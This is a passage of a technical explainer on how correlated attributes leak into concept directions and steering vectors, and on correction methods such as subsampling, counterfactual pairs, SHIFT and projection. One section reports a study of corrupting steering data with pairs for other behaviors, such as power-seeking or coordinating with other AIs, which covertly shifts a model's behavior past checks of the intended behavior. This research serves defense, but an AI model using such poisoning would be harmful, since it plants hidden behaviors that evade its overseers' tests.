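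They also tested confound regression, which predicts each measurement from the correlated attribute and subtracts the prediction. In the additive model, this replaces x with x − b·d_b. The new difference of means is dₐ − Δₐd_b = (1 − ρ²)u, the numerator of the unmixing formula. It points in the same direction as u but is shorter, because d_b includes some of u. At ρ = 0.9, its length is 19% of u's.

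When Snoek and colleagues applied this correction to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, some scores fell significantly below chance. The correction had made the measurements' correlations with gender smaller than chance would produce. If a correlation is close to zero in the whole dataset but positive in the training set, it has to be negative in the test set, so the classifier learns the wrong sign. In simulations with 1,000 measurements of pure noise and a correlated attribute identical to the target, accuracy fell to 0%. Fitting the correction on the training set alone and then applying it to both sets removed this bias. On the brain scans, this gave a score of around 70%, which was above chance but below the score from brain size alone.

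Snoek and colleagues conclude that only this last procedure is appropriate. But their evidence concerns accuracy, and a concept direction can be sound even when the measured accuracy is unreliable. If the choice of which examples to drop depends only on a and b, each cell's average activation stays the same apart from noise, so subsampling does not bias the difference of means. Subsampling does change the mix of examples in the test set, so accuracy there may not carry over to the original population. When b has two values, reporting accuracy separately for the four cells avoids this problem.

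Matching on a continuous attribute can also narrow the range of the data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which would discard many of the strongest and weakest people. The model would then be trained on less data, with none from either extreme.

### When the minority cells are empty

All these methods fail if the data contain only female nurses and male professors. There are no male nurses for subsampling to keep or for weighting to count more heavily, and comparing professions within a gender is impossible because neither gender includes both. In the unmixing formula, Δₐ and Δ_b are both 1 and the two contaminated directions are identical, so the result is 0/0. Adding any vector t to u and subtracting it from v leaves both cell averages unchanged, so even a larger sample cannot separate u from v.

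One empty cell is less serious. If the data include female professors but no male nurses, comparing nurses with professors among women still gives u. Regression gives the same answer because the weight n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) is zero for men. Whether the direction also fits male nurses depends on additivity, which can't be tested without data on them.

When both minority cells are empty, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. A researcher could estimate v from male and female lawyers and subtract it from dₐ = u + v, assuming that gender shifts the activations of lawyers and nurses equally. Other sources are edited pairs of inputs and human judgment about which parts of a classifier relate to the task.

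Marks and colleagues took this third route with their profession classifier, which had trained on only male professors and female nurses. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. These learned directions, called features, often respond to something a person can recognize, such as language associated with women. The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

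1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's output. There were 67.
2. Have a person judge each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.
3. Switch off the features that seem irrelevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data with those features switched off.

The table shows accuracy on data with equal numbers of all four combinations. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% means no reliance on gender.

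| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers used no labeled examples from the minority cells to make these changes. For comparison, they used balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Switching those off gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5%, but only 62.9% in the worst cell. So choosing features by human judgment worked at least as well as choosing them with labels. But gender is an easy case because people know how it shows up in text. A reviewer might not recognize a difference in formatting or data source from a list of texts.

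On larger models, most of the gain in accuracy came from retraining. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. Switching features off reduced the match with gender from 79.5% to 51.6%, but profession accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.8%, and accuracy in the worst cell was still 43.7%. Retraining raised both accuracies, to 94.2% and 92.4% respectively. Results on the even larger Gemma-2-9B followed the same pattern. The original classifier may have relied so heavily on gender that it had learned little about profession, or switching features off may have shifted its scores relative to the threshold. Retraining would correct either problem.

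Yin and colleagues also tested probes limited to a few features. These reached 90.5% on the 2B model and 95.0% on the 9B model, well above SHIFT without retraining and slightly below SHIFT with retraining. On Marks and colleagues' original model, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) raised profession accuracy by 1.7 percentage points with sparse autoencoders specialized for the subject matter.

### SHIFT as a benchmark

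Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a test of sparse autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human reviewer with a language model. Its ratings agreed only moderately with 60 labels assigned by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The benchmark's score is the share of the possible improvement that switching features off achieves:

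score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this measure, Marks and colleagues' result without retraining is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so later work often left the filter out.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to more than 200 sparse autoencoders, using four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. On Gemma-2-2B, a design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, scored best. Most other designs did worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, even when the researchers switched off more features to compensate. They suggest that larger dictionaries split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so switching off a limited number leaves part of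 the concept in place.

However, this benchmark selects the features using a probe trained on labels for the unwanted attribute. Anyone with labels that distinguish gender from profession could use regression instead. The scores therefore measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates two known concepts, and are weaker evidence of how well people can identify an unwanted concept when the minority cells are empty.

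*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used a language model to identify spurious features in probes that performed poorly on altered data. Removing them raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, but spurious correlations were not the main reason the probes failed. At least one important feature did not respond reliably to the altered data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that baselines with frozen random components matched fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests, including interpretability and causal editing. So a feature that looks meaningful to a reviewer is weak evidence that the network uses that concept.

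### Which attributes to hold fixed

Balancing an attribute or including it in a regression requires labels for it. White tried to sharpen images by subtracting a "blurry" vector, but this also brightened them because the labelers tended to call dark images blurry. The dataset had no brightness labels, so White could not balance it for brightness. White instead blurred a large set of images with a filter and compared them with the originals, which kept brightness the same in both sets.

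Balancing one labeled attribute can still reduce the influence of others that correlate with the target through it. When Denton and colleagues computed face directions, they balanced "male" as well as "smiling" to try to disentangle the many attributes that correlate with "male". If lipstick is more common among smiling people only because women smile more in these photographs, balancing gender also keeps lipstick out of the smiling direction.

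Errors in the gender labels leave part of the leak in place, especially when the minority cells are small. In the example with 475 female and 25 male nurses, suppose that 5% of the gender labels are wrong. About 24 of the women and 24 of the 25 men will then be labeled "male", so half of the nurses with that label are women. Almost all of the professors labeled "male" are men. Comparing nurses and professors within this group therefore still includes about half of the "female" shift, and by symmetry so does the comparison among people labeled "female". Adjusting for gender only reduces the leak from 0.9v to about 0.5v.

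Holding an attribute fixed can create a spurious correlation. For example, people in photographs may have their mouths open because they are smiling or talking. Among open-mouthed people, those who aren't smiling are more likely to be talking. A smile direction estimated within this group will point partly away from talking, even if smiling and talking are unrelated in the whole collection. This can happen whenever the attribute held fixed is caused by both the target and something else.

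The choice also depends on what the direction is for. The mouth-opening part of White's smile vector should be removed to control smiles and open mouths separately, but someone who wants typical smiles might keep it, because it reflects how faces usually change when people smile. A direction for "nurse" estimated only from biographies that mention patients would lose some of what distinguishes nurses from professors.

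Snoek and colleagues make the same point about their own field: "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound." They treated brain size as a confound because they wanted to study local differences in brain structure, and men's larger brains partly reflect larger bodies. A researcher interested in every difference between men's and women's brains would include size.

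## Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs can balance even attributes that nobody has labeled or thought of, whereas weighting and regression correct only for labeled attributes. The researcher writes or generates two versions of each input, one with the target attribute and one without it, and averages the differences between their activations. Whatever the two versions share cancels, so the quality of the direction depends on what else the edit changes.

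### The average over pairs is a difference of means

Let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the activations of the two versions of input i. With n pairs,

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ xᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ xᵢ⁻

The right-hand side is the ordinary difference of means. Shuffling which negative version goes with which positive one would give the same vector, so the benefit comes entirely from the balance in the data. If b has the same value in both versions of every pair, it is equally common on the two sides and Δ is 0. The same is true of topic, writing style and anything else the edit leaves unchanged. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) subtracts class means when the data are unpaired, and compares matched versions of the same input when they exist, to reduce confounding by content.

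Pairs also remove chance imbalances. With 50 unrelated examples in each class, the rates of b typically differ by about 0.1, but with 50 pairs they don't differ. The estimate is also more precise. If the noise in one entry of the activation has variance σ² and a correlation of r between the two versions, the average difference over n pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − r)/n in that entry. At r = 0.9, 100 pairs give the same precision as 1,000 unrelated examples per class.

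These results apply to the difference of means. A probe trained on the same pairs can still tilt away from an attribute whose direction overlaps with u, as it does in any balanced dataset.

### White's blur vector

White replaced CelebA's blur labels with counterfactual pairs, each a photograph and a copy blurred with a Gaussian filter. The vector from the labels had also brightened images, but the vector from the pairs made them visibly sharper without this side effect.

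The filter barely changes an image's overall brightness and keeps the same person, pose and background, so the two sets were balanced for all of these without labels for them. White judged the results by eye. The vector represents only the kind of blur the filter produces, and blur from a moving camera might shift the activation differently.

### A definition based on word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use counterfactual pairs to define what a concept direction is. They start from the vectors that a language model stores for the words it can output. The dot product of such a vector with the model's final activation determines how likely the word is to come next. If γ(y) is the vector for the word y, a concept has a direction g when every counterfactual pair satisfies

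γ(y⁺) − γ(y⁻) = c·g, with c > 0

For the step from male to female, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" must therefore point in the same direction, though their lengths can differ because c can vary. The words in each pair must differ only in the target concept, and every pair for that concept must give the same direction.

Park and colleagues contrast counterfactual pairs with a probe. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use that correlation. The difference between "roi" and "king" would not reflect it, because both words refer to a man.

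They also define a direction for the activations that a model computes from a prompt. A pair might be "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The two prompts must differ in how likely the next word is to express the target concept, but not in how likely it is to express any concept that can vary independently of the target. Prompts that meet this condition exactly are hard to find, so the researchers derived these directions from the word directions.

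Real word pairs fit the definition only approximately. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, estimating each direction as the average difference over its pairs. They then compared each pair's difference with the average of the others. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs were much better aligned with this average than random pairs of words were. The exception was the concept that relates a thing to one of its parts.

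### When the edit changes something else

If the edit also changes b in some pairs, the gap is

Δ = (share of pairs in which b switches on with a) − (share in which b switches off)

Averaging the differences within counterfactual pairs cancels side effects that are equally likely to go one way or the other, but side effects that usually go the same way remain in the estimated concept direction. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not reduce them.

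Word frequency, for example, was one of the 27 concepts, and its pairs of common and less common synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible", shared a direction. So if the male words in a set of gender pairs are more common than the female ones, the gender direction will include some of the frequency direction.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, tested whether word frequency, which has nothing to do with gender, affects the gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. They trained word embeddings on a large collection of English text, then trained them again after doubling the number of sentences containing "boy", which made the word more common without changing the contexts it appeared in. The difference between "boy" and "girl" changed modestly in length, by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its cosines with the differences for the other pairs also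 changed noticeably.

To correct for word frequency, Wang and colleagues removed one of the embeddings' main axes of variation before estimating the gender direction, because earlier work had linked these axes to frequency. They then removed gender with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 55.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% without the frequency correction and 50% by chance.

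This comparison favors the new method, because the researchers had chosen the axis that lowered the clustering score most. In a separate test of systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences fell from 19.7 to 7.7 points for one sentence type and from 2.3 to 0.9 for another. The axis therefore affected gender bias, but neither test shows that frequency was the reason.

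### Answer letters in contrast prompts

Many steering vectors for language models come from multiple-choice prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) studied a standard version of this method. Each prompt contains a question and two options, labeled (A) and (B), one of which shows the target behavior. The researcher appends each letter in turn, records the activation at that letter, and averages the difference between the two activations across prompts.

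The two versions of a prompt differ only in the letter. If B always marked the target behavior, Δ would be 1 for the letter, and the vector would be u + t, where t is the shift from A to B. Randomizing the letters makes about half the differences u + t and the rest u − t, so t cancels in the average.

An independent coin flip for each of 400 pairs would typically leave a Δ of about 0.05 in either direction. This can matter if t is much longer than u, which is a reason to split the letters exactly evenly. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters, and also balanced "Yes" and "No" in datasets with those options.

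They then tested the vectors on 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer changed as they added more of the vector. In several datasets, adding the vector lowered this preference on almost half of the questions.

The effect still depended on the answer format. Steering was generally easier when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The preferred letter was B in a dataset about accepting a change of goals and A in one about self-awareness. The letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

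If the vector still contained a component of t, it would produce this pattern, because that component would help when B is the target answer and hurt when A is. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode such spurious factors. But the model could also respond unevenly to a vector that contains no t. Or the shift for the target behavior may itself depend on the letter, in which case the average mixes two different directions. Randomization removes the letter's own shift from the average, but it cannot make the behavior's shift the same for both letters.

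Researchers often check whether the pairs' differences point in similar directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that higher cosine similarity between the differences predicts more effective steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the average cosine similarity between each difference and the final vector.

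However, agreement between pairs does not rule out a leak. Suppose u and t are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 5, and there is no noise. If B always marks the target behavior, every difference is u + t and the average cosine is 1, although the vector mostly represents the letter. With balanced letters, the vector is exactly u, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.20 with it.

### Pairs written by language models

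Researchers now often have a language model write the pairs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the model only to list 100 subjects for each concept. A template then turns each subject into a pair such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". This balances the subjects perfectly, but every pair for a concept uses the same two contrasting words. Δ is therefore 1 for anything else that distinguishes those words, such as their frequency, and adding subjects doesn't help. Pairs with several synonyms for "happy" and "sad" could average out some of these differences.

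Looser pairs differ in more than the target concept. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts also differ in medium and audience. If every pair followed this pattern, formality would be indistinguishable in the data from the difference between emailing a colleague and texting a friend.

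The age direction in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* also changed gender. To correct this, the paper prompted the language model for balanced pairs such as "a young person" and "an old person". It also averaged only the activations for the words that express age. In the example shown, the new direction changed age with less effect on gender.

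Unintended differences can remain even in data designed for steering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) audits a dataset of responses written at five levels of warmth. The warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases, by 7.7 words on average. A difference of means between these two levels would therefore include the effect of this extra length. A classifier using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and pronouns, identified the level 43.1% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

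The same paper recommends running such a classifier before accepting a steering dataset. It cites an audit of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. In the audit, surface features of the answers alone separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the pairs with the most obvious cues lowered this to 0.528, close to chance. This method can balance only the cues that the classifier measures, whereas perfect pairs would also balance unmeasured attributes.

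Language models also make outright errors when they edit text:

- **The edit fails.** Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, report that methods which edit a text in one pass often fail to change its label reliably. If 30% of the texts come back unchanged, their differences are zero and the average is 0.7u, which is too short but points the right way. If the model also polishes the style of every text it edits, the average becomes 0.7u plus the whole shift for polish.
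- **The language changes.** *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) finds that models asked to edit texts in languages such as Arabic or Swahili often answer in English. If this happened in 10% of the pairs, always on the edited side, Δ would be 0.1 for English. Language was among the strongest features in the 2026 contest on Qwen3-1.7B, so even this could produce a large leak.
- **The instructions leak into the text.** In an experiment with an older model, *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used sample edits that mentioned a weightlifter from New Zealand. The model's rewrites of 100 unrelated sentences included 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. With a different set of samples, there were none.

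### Rewriting twice

Some side effects occur in nearly every rewrite, whatever the instruction. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when they asked it to change only the target attribute. If the originals with the attribute have more typos than those without it, comparing originals with rewrites will mix the effect of the attribute with the effect of the typos.

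One solution is to rewrite each text twice, first to the opposite value of the attribute and then back, and to compare the two rewrites. Suppose an original has the target attribute and typos, and its activation is m + u + p, where u is the shift caused by the attribute, p is the shift caused by the typos, and m is the rest. The first rewrite removes both the attribute and the typos, which leaves m. The second restores only the attribute, which gives m + u. Subtracting the first rewrite from the second gives u, while subtracting it from the original gives u + p.

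Reber and colleagues used this method to study reward models, which score a language model's responses, rather than to estimate concept directions. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel on the score. The true effect should be about zero. One review scored −7.6 with typos and −5.6 after either rewrite. Comparing the original with its rewrite would make the first letter appear to change the score by 2 points, but the two rewrites have the same score. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

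The proof assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and that they add to the score independently of the target attribute. Correcting typos can meet the first condition, but a tendency to make warm responses longer than cold ones does not, so a warmth direction would still include length after rewriting twice.

### Attributes without a minimal edit

Some attributes are hard to change without changing others. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the gender in a simple sentence, but turning a professor's biography into a nurse's requires replacing mentions of lectures and publications with mentions of wards and patients. The researcher has to decide which of these changes belong to the concept. Kumar and colleagues argue that for most sensitive or spurious concepts, nobody can know the correct change to the input.

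*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no word pairs comparable to "king" and "queen", and that the words in a single pair can differ in several concepts at once. Other concepts have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the example of whether a text is about an animal. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives another, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge found in a language model. For such concepts, the choice of negative examples determines which other attributes the direction captures. If the negatives were about furniture, for instance, an animal direction would also capture the difference between living and nonliving things.

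When a language model edits the text, the instruction helps define the attribute. Reber and colleagues note that asking for a "more helpful" response differs from asking for one that is more helpful because it provides additional information. The second instruction makes extra detail part of the concept, so it is unsuitable for a researcher who wants to exclude length from helpfulness.

### The range of contexts

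Even perfect pairs give a direction only for the contexts they cover. If the "nurse" shift differs between men and women, the average shift depends on the share of pairs about women, just as the directions from the other methods depend on their weights.

Tan and colleagues tested how well their vectors transferred to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But steering was weaker on average with the new prompts, and transfer tended to be worse when the added instructions changed the model's behavior more. This problem is greatest when researchers steer a model toward something it would not normally do, which is often their goal.

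The form of the prompt also affects the direction. Braun and colleagues compared seven types of prompt for the same behaviors. All seven gave vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. Pairs should therefore resemble the inputs the researcher plans to use the direction on. A happiness vector from four-word sentences about chefs may work on long conversations, but the pairs are no evidence that it will.

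## Steering side effects and projecting out the unwanted component

A leak in a detector causes errors mainly in the minority cells, but a leak in a steering vector affects every output. Steering with the difference of means changes each activation to

x′ = x + k·d = x + k·u + kΔ·v

Steering therefore adds kΔ times the correlated attribute's shift to the activation, whatever the prompt is about. Suppose a researcher steers toward "nurse" with a vector for which Δ is 0.3. At k = 1, the activation moves by the full "nurse" shift and by 30% of the "female" shift. Raising k for a stronger effect increases both shifts. At k = 3.3, an activation from a man's biography moves about as far toward "female" as if its subject had been a woman.

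Researchers often use strong steering. Xenos and colleagues scale each steering vector to a fraction of the activation's length, and the best fraction for their own method was usually at least half. When researchers fix the vector's total length this way, any unwanted component also weakens the intended effect. If the cosine between d and u is 0.55, as in the earlier example with lengths 1 and 5, the vector moves the activation only 55% as far along u as a clean vector of the same length would. Raising the strength compensates, but it also moves the activation further from its normal range, which tends to make the text less fluent.

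*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* gives the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm but not sycophantic, an unusual combination. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. The cause could be a leak, a true overlap between the two directions, or both.

### A steering vector for an answer instead of an ability

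Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a vector meant to improve reasoning. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one statement entails or contradicts another. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. It accepted 99.7% of 11,427 valid inferences, such as from "Alice is a friend of Bob" to "Bob is a friend of Alice". It also accepted all 4,957 invalid ones, such as from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice".

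To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos took 100 contradictions that the model had labeled correctly with the help of worked examples and 100 that it had mislabeled. They subtracted the average activation of the failures from that of the successes. But every success ended with the answer "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment", so the two groups differed completely in their answers (Δ = 1). The difference of means was therefore u + t, where u is whatever distinguishes good reasoning and t is the shift from "entailment" to "contradiction".

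The vector seemed to work when the researchers added it only on contradiction problems, where accuracy reached 100%. They then added it on 500 problems from the kinds of inference that the model already handled well. A vector that improved reasoning should not have changed these answers, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of the 500 problems.

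Other tests also indicated that the vector mostly changed the answer:

- Adding the vector only at the word that states the answer had the full effect. Adding it only during the reasoning before that word had none.
- Directly raising the model's score for the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning benchmarks. On one of them, accuracy was 50% both before and after steering, although every answer had changed from "entailment" to "contradiction".
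- A vector from naturally written sentences, instead of templates, reduced accuracy on problems the model had handled well to 35.4%.

Yuan and Vlachos name three possible fixes but report no results for them: balancing successes and failures across the two correct answers, projecting the vector away from the output directions of the answer words, and swapping the labels in the examples. They tested two other changes. Using the main axis of variation instead of the difference of means still reduced accuracy on the entailment problems to 44.2%. Steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13 raised overall accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9%, but it turned 3,465 correct answers into wrong ones.

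Balancing the data would be difficult with this model. A success means "contradiction" on a contradiction problem and "entailment" on an entailment problem, so the answer cancels out of the estimate only if the data include successes and failures on both kinds of problem. The model got only about 31 of the 11,427 entailment problems wrong, so the estimate would depend heavily on those few cases. Projection doesn't depend on them, but if the vector contains almost nothing except t, projecting out t will leave little that could improve reasoning.

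The evidence on weaker steering is inconsistent. According to the study's text, no strength restored accuracy on contradiction problems without ruining it on entailment problems, but one table lists perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Those figures may cover only contradiction problems.

Scaling vectors to a fixed length can also make a small unwanted component large. Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector after randomly shuffling the success and failure labels, and it too changed every answer to "contradiction". Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers. Shuffling makes the expected difference zero, but chance leaves a small imbalance in the answers between the two groups. If answers account for most of the variation in the activations, the small vector that remains will point mainly along t, and scaling makes it as long as any other.

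### Contaminated steering data

The same problem arises when some of the training pairs show a different behavior. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, replaced part of the data for six behaviors, including seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. Each training set had 800 pairs of responses, one with the behavior and one without. If a share c of the pairs is corrupted, the additive model predicts the following vectors:

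| Corruption | Expected vector |
|---|---|
| Random text on both sides | (1 − c)u |
| Swapped labels | (1 − 2c)u |
| Pairs for another behavior | (1 − c)u + cv |

Random text and swapped labels should shorten the vector without changing its direction, so a researcher can largely compensate by tuning the strength. Coordinated contamination, which adds pairs for another behavior, turns the vector toward v. Anderson and colleagues compared corrupted vectors with clean ones and found that random text and swapped labels barely changed the angle, while coordinated contamination changed it systematically and usually made the model show more of the injected behavior.

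Steering toward the intended behavior still mostly worked when 10% to 20% of the pairs were corrupted, and scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed. A researcher who checks only the intended behavior and general ability could therefore miss an injected behavior.

The effect also depended on how the two behaviors were related. Suppose u and v have equal length and c is 0.3. If the directions are perpendicular, the vector's component along u falls from 1 to 0.70. With a cosine of −0.67, which Anderson and colleagues measured between coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction, it falls to 0.50, because the injected pairs partly cancel the intended shift. With a cosine of 0.80, as between coordinating with other AIs and seeking power, it falls only to 0.94. Consistent with this, opposed behaviors clearly weakened steering in the experiments, while similar ones had small,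 inconsistent effects and sometimes improved it.

One possible defense is to replace the ordinary average with a robust mean, which gives less weight to examples far from the center of the data. The best robust mean Anderson and colleagues tried almost fully restored steering when up to 30% of the pairs were random text, and it also helped with swapped labels and opposed behaviors. It was less reliable when the behaviors were similar. When they contaminated wealth-seeking data with power-seeking pairs, the robust mean gave more weight to the injected pairs and turned the vector further toward power-seeking. A training set ten times as large did not solve the problem.

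Robust means are also poorly suited to removing ordinary correlations, because the examples that cause the leak are typical. If 90% of the nurses are women, the male nurses are far from the center, and a robust mean would increase Δ by giving them less weight.

### How projection can reverse the leak

If the correlated attribute's direction v is known, a researcher can subtract the vector's component along it:

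d − [(d·v)/|v|²]v

When u and v are perpendicular, projecting out v turns u + Δv into u. But an estimate of v made from the same examples as d also contains some of u.

Take the simplest case, in which u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, and both gaps equal the correlation ρ between the labels. The two differences of means are

dₐ = u + ρv

d_b = v + ρu

Their dot product is 2ρ, and the squared length of d_b is 1 + ρ². Projecting d_b out of dₐ therefore gives

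dₐ − [2ρ/(1 + ρ²)]d_b = [(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)]·(u − ρv)

The leak is as large as before, relative to u, but its sign is reversed, so a "nurse" vector that made people more female now makes them more male. The projection overshoots because d_b points partly toward u, which forces a vector perpendicular to d_b to tilt away from v. At ρ = 0.3, the projection subtracts 0.55 times d_b, while the unmixing formula subtracts 0.3 times d_b.

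Comparing the result with d_b will not reveal the error, because the cosine between them is exactly 0, which makes the leak appear to be gone.

Projecting directions out one at a time is the Gram–Schmidt process. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) points out that its result depends on the order of the vectors. Here, the vector that comes first keeps its leak, and the leak in the other one changes sign. Löwdin's symmetric method adjusts all the vectors together, so their order doesn't matter. *LOCU* (2026) gives the formula

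E = S·G^(−1/2), where G = SᵀS

The columns of S are the original vectors, G contains all their dot products, and the columns of E are the new vectors, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

In the simple case, this recovers u and v exactly. Let M be the 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. Then:

1. The contaminated vectors are S = [u v]M.
2. Because u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, G = M².
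3. So G^(−1/2) = M⁻¹, and E = [u v]MM⁻¹ = [u v].

The first column of E is (dₐ − ρd_b)/(1 − ρ²), which matches the unmixing formula. The correlation turns u and v toward each other by equal angles, and the symmetric method turns them back, also by equal angles.

### Unequal lengths and overlapping directions

The symmetric method is no longer exact when one shift is longer than the other or when the true directions overlap. The table shows the cosine with u for ρ = 0.3, assuming unlimited data. For the symmetric method, both estimated vectors are first scaled to length 1.

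| True directions | Uncorrected | d_b projected out | Symmetric | Unmixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, equal lengths | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perpendicular, v five times as long | 0.55 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Perpendicular, v one fifth as long | above 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cosine of 0.5, equal lengths | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

If v is r times as long as u and perpendicular to it, projection leaves a multiple of u − (ρ/r²)v. When r is 5, the reversed leak is 1/25 the size of the original, because d_b points almost entirely along v. Projection works well against strongly represented attributes, which cause the largest leaks. It does harm when the attribute is weakly represented, because d_b then points mostly along u.

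Unmixing is exact in every row, but it requires differences of means for both attributes from the same labeled data. Researchers have good reason to use projection instead when their direction for b comes from another source, where b is unrelated to a.

When the true directions overlap, projection and the symmetric method can damage estimates that had no leak. If ρ is 0 and the true directions have a cosine of 0.5, both differences of means are already correct, but projection turns the estimate of u by 30 degrees and the symmetric method turns it by 15.

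If u and v overlap, adding even the true u moves the activation along v by u·v, which can change how strongly the network represents b. Projecting out v prevents this movement but also removes part of u. When the cosine between u and v is 0.8, only 60% of u's length is left.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for five personality traits overlapped, for instance those for agreeableness and openness. Making them all perpendicular reduced the overlap but made steering substantially less effective. The paper attributes this to some traits sharing meaning that the model needs to write coherently. Xenos and colleagues also cite findings that perpendicular vectors may not affect behavior independently, because later layers can combine the changes they make.

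*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* uses a change of coordinates to steer warmth and sycophancy. It describes each activation by one coordinate per steering vector plus a remainder, so moving along one vector leaves the other coordinates unchanged. When the model was steered toward warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time, ordinary vector addition gave a warmth score of 30.0 and the new method gave 42.0, with sycophancy at 51.5 in both cases. Both warmth scores were well below the unsteered model's 61.5.

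The change of coordinates cannot itself remove a leak, because adding an amount to one coordinate and converting back is the same as adding that amount of the original vector, which still contains the leak. The improvement therefore probably comes from how far the method moves each coordinate. A second version, which sets the coordinates to target values instead of adding a fixed amount, had a warmth score of 43.0.

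### Training directions to be perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues build the adjustment into the estimation. They fit the directions for all labeled attributes together and minimize

fitting error + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The fitting error measures how well the directions and labels reproduce the activations. Each row of C is one concept direction, so CCᵀ contains all their dot products, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only if every direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and a second weight can increase it for chosen pairs of concepts, such as beards and neckties.

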